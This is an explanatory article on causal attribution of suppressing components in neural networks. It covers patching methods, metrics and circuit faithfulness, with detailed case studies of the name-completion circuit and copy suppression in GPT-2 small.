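# Causal attribution of components that suppress other components in neural networks

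## What does it mean for one component to suppress another?

Causal attribution in neural networks is the attempt to find which internal parts of a network produced a given output, and how much each one mattered. Most of this work looks for parts that push the network towards the output it produced. Trained networks also contain parts that mainly suppress a candidate answer or another part of the network, and parts that act by switching off one of these suppressors. Both kinds are harder to find because their effect is to prevent something from happening.

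A *component* is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on separately. Most of the evidence about suppression comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and especially from GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that is small enough for researchers to examine part by part.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. At each position it holds a long vector of numbers, which starts as a code for the token there and then passes through a series of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original code and everything that earlier layers wrote. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer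 Circuits*, describe this running vector, the *residual stream*, as a communication channel. Because layers only add to the stream, a later component can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, perhaps to free up room in the stream.

*Attention heads* move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector at every position up to that point, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds a weighted mix of what it reads at those positions to the residual stream. Which positions a head attends to and what it copies from them depend on separate sets of parameters, so another component can change where the head attends without changing what it copies from each position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

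*Neurons* sit in the layers between the attention layers, the so-called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, and work within a single position. A neuron with input weights w_in, output weights w_out and bias b reads the stream x and computes an activation

a = σ(w_in · x + b),

then adds a · w_out to the stream. The function σ lets large positive values through and flattens negative ones to zero or close to it. The input weights thus settle when the neuron fires and the output weights what its firing does further on.

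Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers train a second network to re-express the model's activity in terms of *features*. There are many more features than neurons, but only a few are active at a time, and they more often correspond to one recognisable concept. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Because features belong to the second network, findings about them are hypotheses about the original model until someone tests them there.

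After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each component's write makes its own positive or negative contribution to each logit, apart from a rescaling step (layer normalisation) that all the contributions share. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a token can lose probability when another token's logit rises, even if no component has lowered the first token's logit.

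### Causal claims, clean inputs and contrast inputs

A causal claim about a component is a claim about what would have happened if its activation had been different. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this idea to David Hume and to the philosopher David Lewis, for whom an event depends on a cause if the event would not have occurred without it. Neural networks suit this treatment unusually well because a researcher can run the model on an input, set one component to a value it would not otherwise have taken, recompute everything after it, and observe the output. The resulting claim holds for that input, that substitute value and that measure of the output. A component that appears to suppress another under one choice may appear to have no effect under a different one.

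Substitute values often come from a second input. The *clean input* is the one whose behaviour the researcher wants to explain, and the *contrast input* (many papers call it "corrupted") is an altered version that supplies the replacement values. In Mueller's example, the clean input is "The manager", which calls for "is", and the contrast input is "The managers", which calls for "are". The two differ mainly in grammatical number, so swapping a component's activation from one to the other tests whether the component carries information about number. Other designs use a contrast input that has no clear answer instead of one with the opposite answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied sentences in which one of two names is the right ending, and took replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names, where no name is the obvious choice.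 In both designs, the contrast input affects which components the test can detect. A suppressor that is equally active on both inputs will look irrelevant, because swapping its values changes almost nothing.

The usual measure is the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. (Mueller subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.) It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so a logit difference of 2 means that the correct token is about seven times as probable as the wrong one. The logit difference alone can't show whether a component suppresses a token. If "is" is correct and "are" is wrong, raising the logit of "is" has the same effect on the measure as lowering the logit of "are" by the same amount, and lowering both equally has no effect. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the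 two logits separately.

A trained network can depend heavily on suppression even when its task barely requires it, so this dependence is not evidence that the task needs suppression. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that combines the meanings of earlier words using weights that may be negative. Switching off the negative weights in the trained 70-million-parameter model raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 23.5 to 350. A model trained from the start without negative weights had a perplexity only about one point higher than the original model's. The original model depends heavily on suppression because its other parts developed alongside it.

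### Three things that papers call suppression

One common meaning is lowering a token's logit at the output. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) found neurons whose output weights lower the logits of a related group of tokens, such as all those containing an open parenthesis, and leave most others roughly unchanged. In the five copies of GPT-2 medium it compared, neurons that promote a group of tokens become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, until suppressing neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end. Attention heads can also suppress tokens. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) defines a *negative head* as one that mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular next tokens. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components in GPT-2 small predict a second "love"; a negative head attends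 to the first "love" and lowers the logit for repeating it. This reduces the earlier components' effect on the output but leaves them as active as before.

Suppressing components do more than remove mistakes. The suppressing neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined fire far more often when the next token does belong to the group they suppress. The researchers guess that these neurons fire when a token from the group is plausible but not certain, and so weaken a prediction that other neurons have made too strong.

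A second meaning of suppression is *lowering another component's activity*. The target is a neuron, head or feature inside the network, and researchers measure its activation rather than the network's output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for familiar people and topics that reduce the activity of features associated with declining to answer.

The third is *changing where another component attends*. In the name-completion circuit of GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues identified heads that write into the queries of later heads, steering their attention away from the wrong name. The later heads still copy names, but now mostly the right one. Someone who measured only the size of their output could miss the suppression.

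Sometimes a shift of attention also suppresses the head's output. Heads in GPT-2 models frequently put all their attention on the first token of the text, which carries no information about the content. In GPT-2 medium, the vector that the median head reads from this position is about 19 times smaller than those it reads from other positions. Since attention weights sum to one, putting more weight on the first token leaves less for the others, and the head's output shrinks. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that appear to suppress heads this way. When they deleted one layer 4 neuron's contribution to the input of a layer 5 head, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

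In all these cases, we can say that S suppresses T when raising S's activity lowers T's activity or T's effect on the output. A component can also make a model less confident without suppressing any particular component in this sense. For example, one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium does little directly to raise or lower any token's logit relative to the others. Instead, it increases the shared factor that activations are divided by before the logits are computed, which brings all the logits closer together and barely changes the ranking of the tokens.

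### Why a negative weight is not enough

A negative connection from S to T often means that S can suppress T, but S may not do so on a given input. S may be inactive, or T may have been silent anyway. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) makes the second point for image-recognition networks, whose neurons commonly use ReLU, an activation function that turns every negative value into zero. If nothing excites T, its activation is zero with or without the negative input from S, so the negative weight has an effect only when something else is driving T at the same time. For example, a banana detector needs inhibition on a picture of a duck's bill, which has enough yellow curve in it to set the detector off, but the same weights have no effect on a picture of a plain grey wall. When a component writes against a token at the output, there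 is no such floor, but pushing down a token that had almost no chance of coming next still changes almost nothing.

Networks often store more features than they have neurons, an arrangement known as superposition, and the features then interfere with one another. Hamblin and colleagues trained toy networks to compute the absolute values of six independent inputs. With twelve hidden neurons, each input affected only its own output. With fewer, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the two effects largely cancelled. To an analyst, the inhibition would look like one concept suppressing another, when it only offsets interference caused by superposition.

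So a negative connection is a reason to test for suppression with an experiment. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces connections between features in an image generator, rightly offers one such finding only as a hypothesis that a certain feature suppresses cat features when the prompt asks for a dog. To establish suppression on that prompt, one would reduce that feature's activation and check whether the cat features become more active.

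### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, S is active and T is lower than it would otherwise be, so removing S makes T rise.

In the next case, a third component, D, suppresses S, which would otherwise have suppressed T. This is called *double prevention*, and D is the double preventer. Neuroscientists call the same pattern disinhibition. Suppose a baby is asleep and a neighbour is about to ring the doorbell, which would wake the baby. The father stops her at the gate, and the baby sleeps on. He affects the nap only by stopping something that would have ended it, so he would have made no difference if no neighbour had come. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person causes the nap or merely allows it. In a network, removing D matters only if something is driving S. While D is suppressing S, removing S may change nothing, because S is already quiet.

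Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to contain a real case. When Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays, the model output an apology for not being able to answer. When they asked the same about Michael Jordan, it output "Basketball". On their account, a group of "can't answer" features (S) is active by default whenever a user asks a question, and promotes an apology over any answer. Features for known people and topics (D) suppress that group, which allows the model to output the answer (T). Interventions on the model gave results consistent with this account. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, and inhibiting them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words of uncertainty. However, the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the features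 for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The last arrangement involves a *primary* component P and a *backup* B. P does a job and suppresses B while doing it. If P is removed, B takes over, and the output may hardly change. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that start copying the right name only when the heads that normally copy it are removed.

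### What a list of promoters gets wrong

Listing only an output's promoters, the components that write towards it, does not explain the output well enough to predict what happens when a component is removed. The list can still look complete as a description of one undisturbed run.

| Component removed | Prediction from a list of promoters | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| S, while it holds T down | No change, since S does not promote T | T rises |
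| D, while it holds S down | No change, since D writes nothing towards T | S becomes active and T falls |
| P, while it keeps B quiet | The job fails | B takes over and little changes |

McDougall and colleagues therefore warn that attribution methods that look only for positive contributions may miss negative heads, and that backups can make the measured importance of the components they replace unreliable. The second problem is worse in practice because the experiment triggers the compensation that hides the effect.

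An explanation of a model's prediction can look complete even when it leaves out suppression. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into many small pieces and examines which of them matter when the model predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown". Six pieces running alone give "her" a high probability, and they also recover the prediction when "lady" replaces "princess". But these six do not suppress the model's other pathways, which would predict other words. Running the six pieces alone does not reveal this omission, because the competing pathways are switched off too. If those pathways were switched back on without their suppressors, "her" might not remain the top prediction.

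## How does an intervention reveal suppression?

Testing whether S suppresses T on a given input involves choosing the inputs and a metric, replacing S's activation, measuring both T and the output, and tracing the path from S to T. Researchers developed most of these steps to find components that promote an answer, and several common choices hide suppressors or give them the wrong sign.

### Choosing the inputs

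A contrast input can test a suppressor only if it changes whatever activates that suppressor. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of", which reveals components that deal with the particular politician but not those that respond to political leaders in general.

In the name-completion task, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". One contrast input changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right ending but still repeats a name. Another, used by Wang and colleagues, has three unrelated names, none of them repeated. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) scored all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with both contrast inputs. Four heads that help the model notice the repetition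 ranked in the top 26 with the unrelated names, one of them second, but all four fell out of the top 26 with the swapped name.

Some early experiments instead made the contrast input by adding random noise to the vectors for the key words. In the first systematic comparison of patching methods, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested this against replacing a word with a similar one. With noise, but not with word replacement, a first-layer head that detects repeated names appeared to hurt the model's performance, although earlier work had found that it helps. They suspect that the noise disrupted the head's normal behaviour. If so, the head looked like a suppressor only because the input was unnatural. They recommended word replacement.

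### Replacing S's activation

Take a very simple suppressor, where

T = max(0, 3 − 2S)

and S = 1 on the clean input, so T = 1. There are three common ways to ablate S. *Zero ablation* sets S to zero and asks what T would do if S wrote nothing. *Mean ablation* sets S to its average over a dataset and asks what T would do if S were only as active as usual. *Resample ablation* gives S the value it takes on another input, usually the contrast input, and asks what T would do if S behaved as it does there.

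| Replacement | Value of S | Value of T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 3 |
| Mean, if S averages 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Resample, if S is silent on the contrast input | 0 | 3 |
| Resample, if S is equally active there | 1 | 1 |
| Resample, if S is more active there | 1.5 | 0 |

Like resample ablation, mean ablation misses a suppressor that is equally active on every input. In the last row, "ablating" S makes it more active and T falls, which is a reason to record the values of both S and T before and after the replacement.

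Zero ablation does detect constant suppression, but more crudely. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for most activations, and later components may receive inputs unlike anything they normally handle. T may then rise only because the network is malfunctioning. To control for this kind of general damage, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zero-ablate both the set of components they are studying and a random set with the same size and mix of component types, and count only the difference in accuracy. The same control would work for a suspected suppressor. If S suppresses T, removing S should raise T more than removing a random component of the same kind.

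### Noising and denoising

*Noising* is resample ablation with a contrast input. The researcher runs the model on the clean input and patches in S's value from the contrast run. *Denoising* patches S's clean value into the contrast run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. For a suppressor, noising tests whether T would rise without S's clean activity, and denoising tests whether that activity is enough to lower T in the contrast run.

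Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose T = max(0, E − 2S), where E is the excitation T receives from elsewhere. On the clean input, E = 3 and S = 1, and on the contrast input both are zero. Noising S raises T from 1 to 3, which reveals the suppression. Denoising S has no effect, because T is already zero in the contrast run and cannot go lower.

Suppose instead that T always receives an excitation of 3, and that two suppressors are each strong enough to silence it. Both are active on the clean input and silent on the contrast input. Noising one of them leaves T at 0 because the other still silences it, whereas denoising either one takes T from 3 to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same pattern with logic gates. If a behaviour needs both of two components (an AND gate), noising identifies each of them and denoising identifies neither. If either component is enough (an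 OR gate), the reverse is true.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues have since revised this account. They prove that noising and denoising measure quantities that differ by an interaction between the patched component and the rest of the network, and that AND and OR gates are only some of the cases. They also measured how closely the two methods agree when ranking heads. On a subject-verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, where the inputs differ by one word, the rank correlation was 0.996 (1 would be perfect agreement). On name completion, it was 0.919 with the swapped name and 0.509 with unrelated names, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15 with unrelated names. Close agreement does not guarantee a complete answer, because the swapped name also hid the four repetition-detecting heads.

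### Reading T as well as the output

Most patching studies measure only the model's output, which can be badly misleading about suppression. In the earlier example, T = max(0, 3 − 2S) and S = 1, so zero-ablating S raises T from 1 to 3. If the output is T, the ablation raises the output by 2, and S looks harmful. If the output is 4 − T, the same ablation lowers the output from 3 to 1, and S looks like a promoter. S suppresses T in both networks, but in the second, T lowers the output, so S is a double preventer with respect to the output.

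The sign of the effect at the output therefore does not show whether S suppresses anything, but measuring T does, because T rises by 2 in both cases. An unchanged output does not rule out suppression either. If the output were the larger of T and 3, it would be 3 before and after the ablation, and S would look irrelevant.

The kind of suppression determines whether to measure T's activation, T's attention weights or the logit of the token that S writes against. On 500 clean name-completion prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that the *name movers*, the heads that copy the right name to the output, put an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name. Ablating a head that steers their attention away from the wrong name should reduce this average.

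The sign of a component's effect on the output can flip in real models too. GPT-2 small has two *negative name movers*, heads that lower the correct name's logit. One is L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), in which McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising L10H7 in the otherwise intact model raised the logit difference by 1.25, so the head looked harmful. After they ablated the name movers, noising L10H7 instead lowered the logit difference by 0.27, which made it appear helpful.

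### Path patching: isolating the route from S to T

If T rises when S is ablated, S may act on T directly or through components in between. *Path patching* separates these by letting a patch reach only one chosen target:

1. Run the model on the clean and contrast inputs and save the activations.
2. Run the clean input again, but change the input to T so that it contains S's contrast value. Keep every other component's contribution at its clean value. Because the residual stream is a sum, this means subtracting S's clean write from T's input and adding its contrast write.
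3. Recompute T and read it. To see what the change does to the output, let T's new value pass through the rest of the network.

Suppose S also activates a third component M, with M = S, and both inhibit T, so that T = max(0, 3 − S − M). With S = 1, T is 1. Ablating S also sets M to 0 and raises T to 3. Patching only the direct path from S to T, with M held at 1, raises T to 2, so half of the suppression is direct and half goes through M.

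Ordinary patching cannot distinguish some of these arrangements. In one of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, A affects C only through B. In another, A affects C directly, while B takes A as input and cancels part of its effect. Patching A gives the same result in both, but only the second has a direct path from A to C, so patching that path distinguishes them. Identifying a double preventer requires two path-patching tests. Patching the path from D to S should make S more active, and patching the path from S to T should show that S's activity lowers T. Patching the direct path from D to T may have no effect.

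When the target is the output, a component's *direct effect* is its effect along the direct path, and its *indirect effect* is its effect through later components. McDougall and colleagues ablated these paths separately for L10H7 and found that most of the head's effect on the model's prediction error came through the direct path. They could therefore focus their explanation on what the head writes to the output.

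### How metrics hide suppressors

Even when an intervention changes a suppressor's effect, the chosen metric may not show it. The simplest metric is the probability of the right answer, which cannot fall below zero. Lowering a token's logit by 2 reduces a probability of 50% to 12%, but a probability of 2% only to 0.3%. The right answer is often already unlikely in a contrast run, so restoring a suppressor hardly changes the answer's probability. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. With word replacement, they detected only one of the two negative name movers using probability, but both using the logit difference. They recommended the logit difference, as does *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024).

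The logit difference can also miss suppression, because it compares only two tokens. Suppose a model chooses between "war", "peace" and "love" after "All's fair in love and". Without a suppressor, their logits are 2, 0 and 2. The suppressor lowers the logit for "love" to 0, which raises the probability of "war" from 47% to 79%. The logit difference between "war" and "peace" remains 2, so it doesn't reflect this change.

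*KL divergence* avoids this by comparing the whole output distribution before and after the intervention. For distributions p and q it is the sum over all tokens of

p · ln(p / q),

which is zero only when the two are identical. In the example, ablating the suppressor gives a KL divergence of about 0.31. McDougall and colleagues used it to study L10H7 on ordinary text, partly because zero has a clear meaning: the ablation has changed nothing. But when a researcher ablates a component in the clean run, KL divergence is positive whether the right answer became more or less likely. It shows that the component matters without showing which way it pushes. It makes sense to use KL divergence to find suppressors and individual logits to work out what they suppress.

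Researchers can also lose suppressors when they rank components by score. Many studies score every component and keep the highest. Ranking by signed score puts promoters first and suppressors last. Ranking by absolute score puts a strong suppressor near the top, but averaging its scores across examples can still remove it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition between circuit-finding methods, describes a team that noticed some connections had positive scores on some examples and negative scores on others. The team filtered out connections whose sign was unstable. This made its circuits behave more like the full model, but such a filter could also discard a connection that suppresses on some prompts and promotes on others.

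### Faithfulness and overshoot

After choosing a set of components, or *circuit*, researchers usually test it by ablating everything else. The standard score is *faithfulness*:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is usually the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the model's performance, and 1 means that it matches the model.

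Suppose m(∅) is zero, a network's promoters add 5 to the logit difference, and a suppressor subtracts 2. The full model then has a logit difference of 3. A circuit with all the promoters but no suppressor has a logit difference of 5, so its faithfulness is 5/3, or 167%. This is called *overshoot*, because the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. An incomplete circuit can also score exactly 100%, for example if it leaves out the suppressor and includes only promoters that together add 3.

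Studies have disagreed about whether overshoot is a fault. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trace the disagreement to two different goals: finding the components that help a model perform a task, and finding every component that affects its performance. They score each goal separately, using circuits that range from 0.1% of the network to all of it. The score for the first goal, the *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR), is the area under the faithfulness curve, so overshoot improves it. The score for the second, the *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD), is the area between that curve and 1, so overshoot and shortfall both worsen it. Higher is better for CPR, and lower is better for CMD.

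We can compare how the two treat a suppressor by dividing the promoters in the example into five components worth 1 each and adding 94 components that do nothing, which brings the network to 100 components.

| Components in the circuit | Faithfulness, signed ranking | Faithfulness, absolute ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | −67% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 167% | 67% |
| 6 to 99 | 167% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
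| **CPR** (average over all sizes) | 1.63 | 0.95 |
| **CMD** (average distance from 1) | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The signed ranking puts the suppressor last, behind the 94 inactive components, so nearly every circuit leaves it out and overshoots the full model's performance. This ranking scores better on CPR, while the absolute ranking scores better on CMD.

Overshoot is common. For name completion in Google's Gemma-2 2B, Arad and colleagues list a CPR of 3.20 for a fast gradient-based approximation to patching, and a CMD of 0.04, close to a perfect match with the model. These scores can't describe the same circuits, because a faithfulness that averages 3.20 is on average at least 2.20 away from 1. The same scoring method can evidently produce circuits that triple the model's preference for the right answer or circuits that reproduce it, depending on how researchers use the scores to select components.

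*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that correctly identifying a suppressor worsens a method's CMD, because the method then includes the suppressor in the circuit, which lowers faithfulness. The table shows that this is right for small circuits. The absolute ranking starts at −67% because it adds the suppressor before any promoter. If the network had only the six active components, the signed ranking would have the better CMD, 0.33 against 0.83. Once the circuit is large enough to include the promoters too, the suppressor improves the match with the full network. CMD weights every circuit size equally, so in a large network the poor scores of the smallest circuits have little effect on it.

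Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, argue that small circuits should count for more, since the point is to narrow a behaviour down to a few components. Their *circuit recognition score* weights sizes on a logarithmic scale and caps faithfulness at 1. They patched heads one at a time on five tasks in three models, and signed rankings averaged 0.59 on this score, compared with 0.50 for absolute rankings. But the cap treats 167% faithfulness the same as 100%, so the score can't show that a suppressor is missing. CMD or the full faithfulness curve is more informative about suppression.

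The choice of summary can decide which method appears better. *Slaying the Hydra* compares a new method with an existing one, Matryoshka Attribution, on the twelve combinations of model and task in MIB. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, but most of its lead came from overshoot. On 1 − CMD, the new method's total was 9.1 out of a possible 12, and Matryoshka Attribution's was 1.0.

This arithmetic assumes that components' effects add up, but in GPT-2 small they do not. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues resample-ablated the 26 heads of the name-completion circuit, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, because the other heads push towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. Ablating only those other heads, with the circuit intact, lowered it by 1.44. Counting attention heads alone, the circuit's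 faithfulness is 61% and that of the remaining heads is −29%. These would sum to 100% if the effects added up, but they sum to 32%.

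## What do the best-studied suppressing attention heads do?

Much of what researchers know about suppressing heads comes from one task, name completion, in one model, GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit for this task and found two kinds of suppressing heads that work in quite different ways. Most later studies start from this circuit.

### The name-completion circuit

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the missing "Mary" is the indirect object, so researchers call the task *indirect object identification*, or IOI. A model can solve it simply by finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names. Wang and colleagues attribute most of this performance to 26 of the model's 144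 heads.

| Heads | Number | Role | What they suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | Detect that "John" is repeated, and where it first appeared | Nothing directly, but they drive the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Pass this information to the name movers | The name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the name they attend to | Some backup heads' attention to names |
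| Negative name movers | 2 | Write against the name they attend to | The logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Help to supply the answer when the name movers are gone | Nothing, in most cases |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output. They first patched each head's direct path to the logits, using the input with unrelated names as the contrast. Patching any of three late heads, the name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each head would write if it attended to a single name. That name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

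Patching either of the two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, raised the logit difference instead of lowering it. Like the name movers, these heads attend to names, but they write in the opposite direction. When the researchers reversed the sign of the heads' output, the attended name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time.

The next step was to find out what steers the name movers towards "Mary". Patching only the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. With all four patched, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These are the *S-inhibition heads*. (The S stands for the subject of the sentence, "John", and not for "suppressor".)

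From the final position, the S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", and they pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which only one signal was different, or both were. The resulting logit difference was roughly

2.31p + 0.99t,

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for one that points to the position of "Mary". Similarly, t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for "Mary". With both signals reversed, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position has more than twice the effect of the name itself, which means that these heads mostly steer attention away from a place in the sentence, whatever name is there.

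The position signal comes from earlier heads. The duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. The induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", which they locate with the help of the previous-token heads. An induction head finds the last occurrence of the current token and usually promotes whatever came next, but here its output also carries the position signal. Altering the position signal in the duplicate-token and induction heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name without moving it had less than 8% of that effect.

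If repetition triggers the suppression, repeating the right name too should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names appeared twice. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

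The researchers found the backup heads by accident when they ablated all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found other heads that now pushed the output towards the answer, and they labelled the eight strongest as backups. Only four of the eight resemble name movers, and three of those four have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, according to Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

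The standard checks give little evidence that the suppressing heads belong in this circuit. The 26-head circuit comes within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference. A smaller circuit with no negative or backup heads comes within 0.1, so a choice based on faithfulness alone would leave these heads out. The 26-head circuit is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model differently, and found some that left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart.

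### Redirecting attention and writing against a token

S-inhibition heads and negative heads are both suppressive, but S-inhibition heads raise the logit difference, the usual measure, while negative heads lower it. Suppose a name mover raises each name's logit by 10 times its attention to that name. Without S-inhibition, its attention to each name is 0.4, so the logit difference is 0. With S-inhibition, its attention is 0.6 to "Mary" and 0.1 to "John", so the logits are 6 and 1 and the difference is 5. A negative head then attends to "Mary" and subtracts 2 from that name's logit, which reduces the difference to 3.

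The S-inhibition heads seem to promote "Mary" and the negative head seems harmful if we look only at the logit difference. But only the negative head writes directly to the logit of either name, so a researcher who measured each head's direct effect on the output would find it but could easily miss the S-inhibition heads.

The indirect effect of S-inhibition heads on a name's logit is easy to confuse with direct suppression. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes these heads as suppressing the repeated name's logit at the final position. The logit of "John" does fall, but only because the name movers copy that name less strongly. Freezing the name movers' attention at the values it has without S-inhibition could distinguish the two accounts. The S-inhibition heads would still lower the logit of "John" if GPT-5's description were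 correct, but would lose most of their effect if Wang and colleagues were right.

### Copy suppression in L10H7

It seems odd for training to produce a head that lowers the right answer. McDougall and colleagues explain this by examining L10H7 on ordinary web text instead of name completion. They argue that its main job is *copy suppression*, which has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
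2. L10H7 attends to that earlier appearance.
3. It lowers the token's logit.

For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", earlier components predict "Adobe" again. L10H7 lowers the logit for "Adobe", which leaves more probability for the real next word, "passwords". In name completion, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so L10H7 suppresses it too. The head looks harmful on this task because the right answer is a name copied from earlier in the text, but the suppression is too weak to change the model's top choice.

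McDougall and colleagues tested how common this is by sampling from the 5% of predictions where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which account for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In this sample, 80% met their criteria for all three steps.

They then tested the second and third steps on the model's weights, using the whole vocabulary. To test what the head writes, they calculated how it would change every logit if it attended to only one token. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. The exceptions include many function words, such as "of" and "the". In real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

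To test what L10H7 attends to, the researchers built a query from the vector that the model uses to predict a given token, and compared it with the keys for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the same token. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to encode and predict tokens, so the head might just have been matching similar vectors. To check this, they repeated the test with queries that represented each token as an input instead of a prediction. Tokens then matched themselves much less often, which suggests that L10H7 responds to predictions in particular.

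Both percentages are shares of vocabulary entries, so a rare word counts as much as "the". They also describe idealised inputs that contain only one token's information. Neither measures how much of the head's behaviour on real text is copy suppression.

### What "76.9% explained" means

To answer that question, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. It has two parts:

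- **Attention.** Keep what the head copies from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts at that point. Replace what it copies from all the others with an average.
- **Writing.** From each token that remains, keep only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit.

They measured how far this changed the model's predictions, using KL divergence, and compared it with mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect:

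effect explained = 1 − D(copy suppression kept) / D(direct effect removed),

where each D is an average over ordinary text. The result was 76.9%. In other words, keeping only copy suppression disturbs the predictions 23.1% as much as removing the head's direct effect altogether. It does not mean that the head performs copy suppression 76.9% of the time.

Most of the shortfall comes from the restriction on writing. That restriction alone leaves 81.1% explained, while the restriction on attention alone leaves 95.2%. One likely reason is that L10H7 also suppresses related words, such as "prison" after "prisons". The ablation discards much of that effect because it keeps only the suppression of the exact token.

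The figure covers only the direct effect, but part of L10H7's influence passes through other components, including the second negative head. It also gives little information about how the head chooses where to attend, because the ablation keeps the head's real attention weights and only filters the tokens they apply to. The account of when L10H7 writes is considerably weaker than the account of what it writes. When the researchers recalculated the attention from the model's predictions, they explained only 25% of the effect. This rose to 61% after they allowed for related words and fitted two adjustment factors for every token in the vocabulary.

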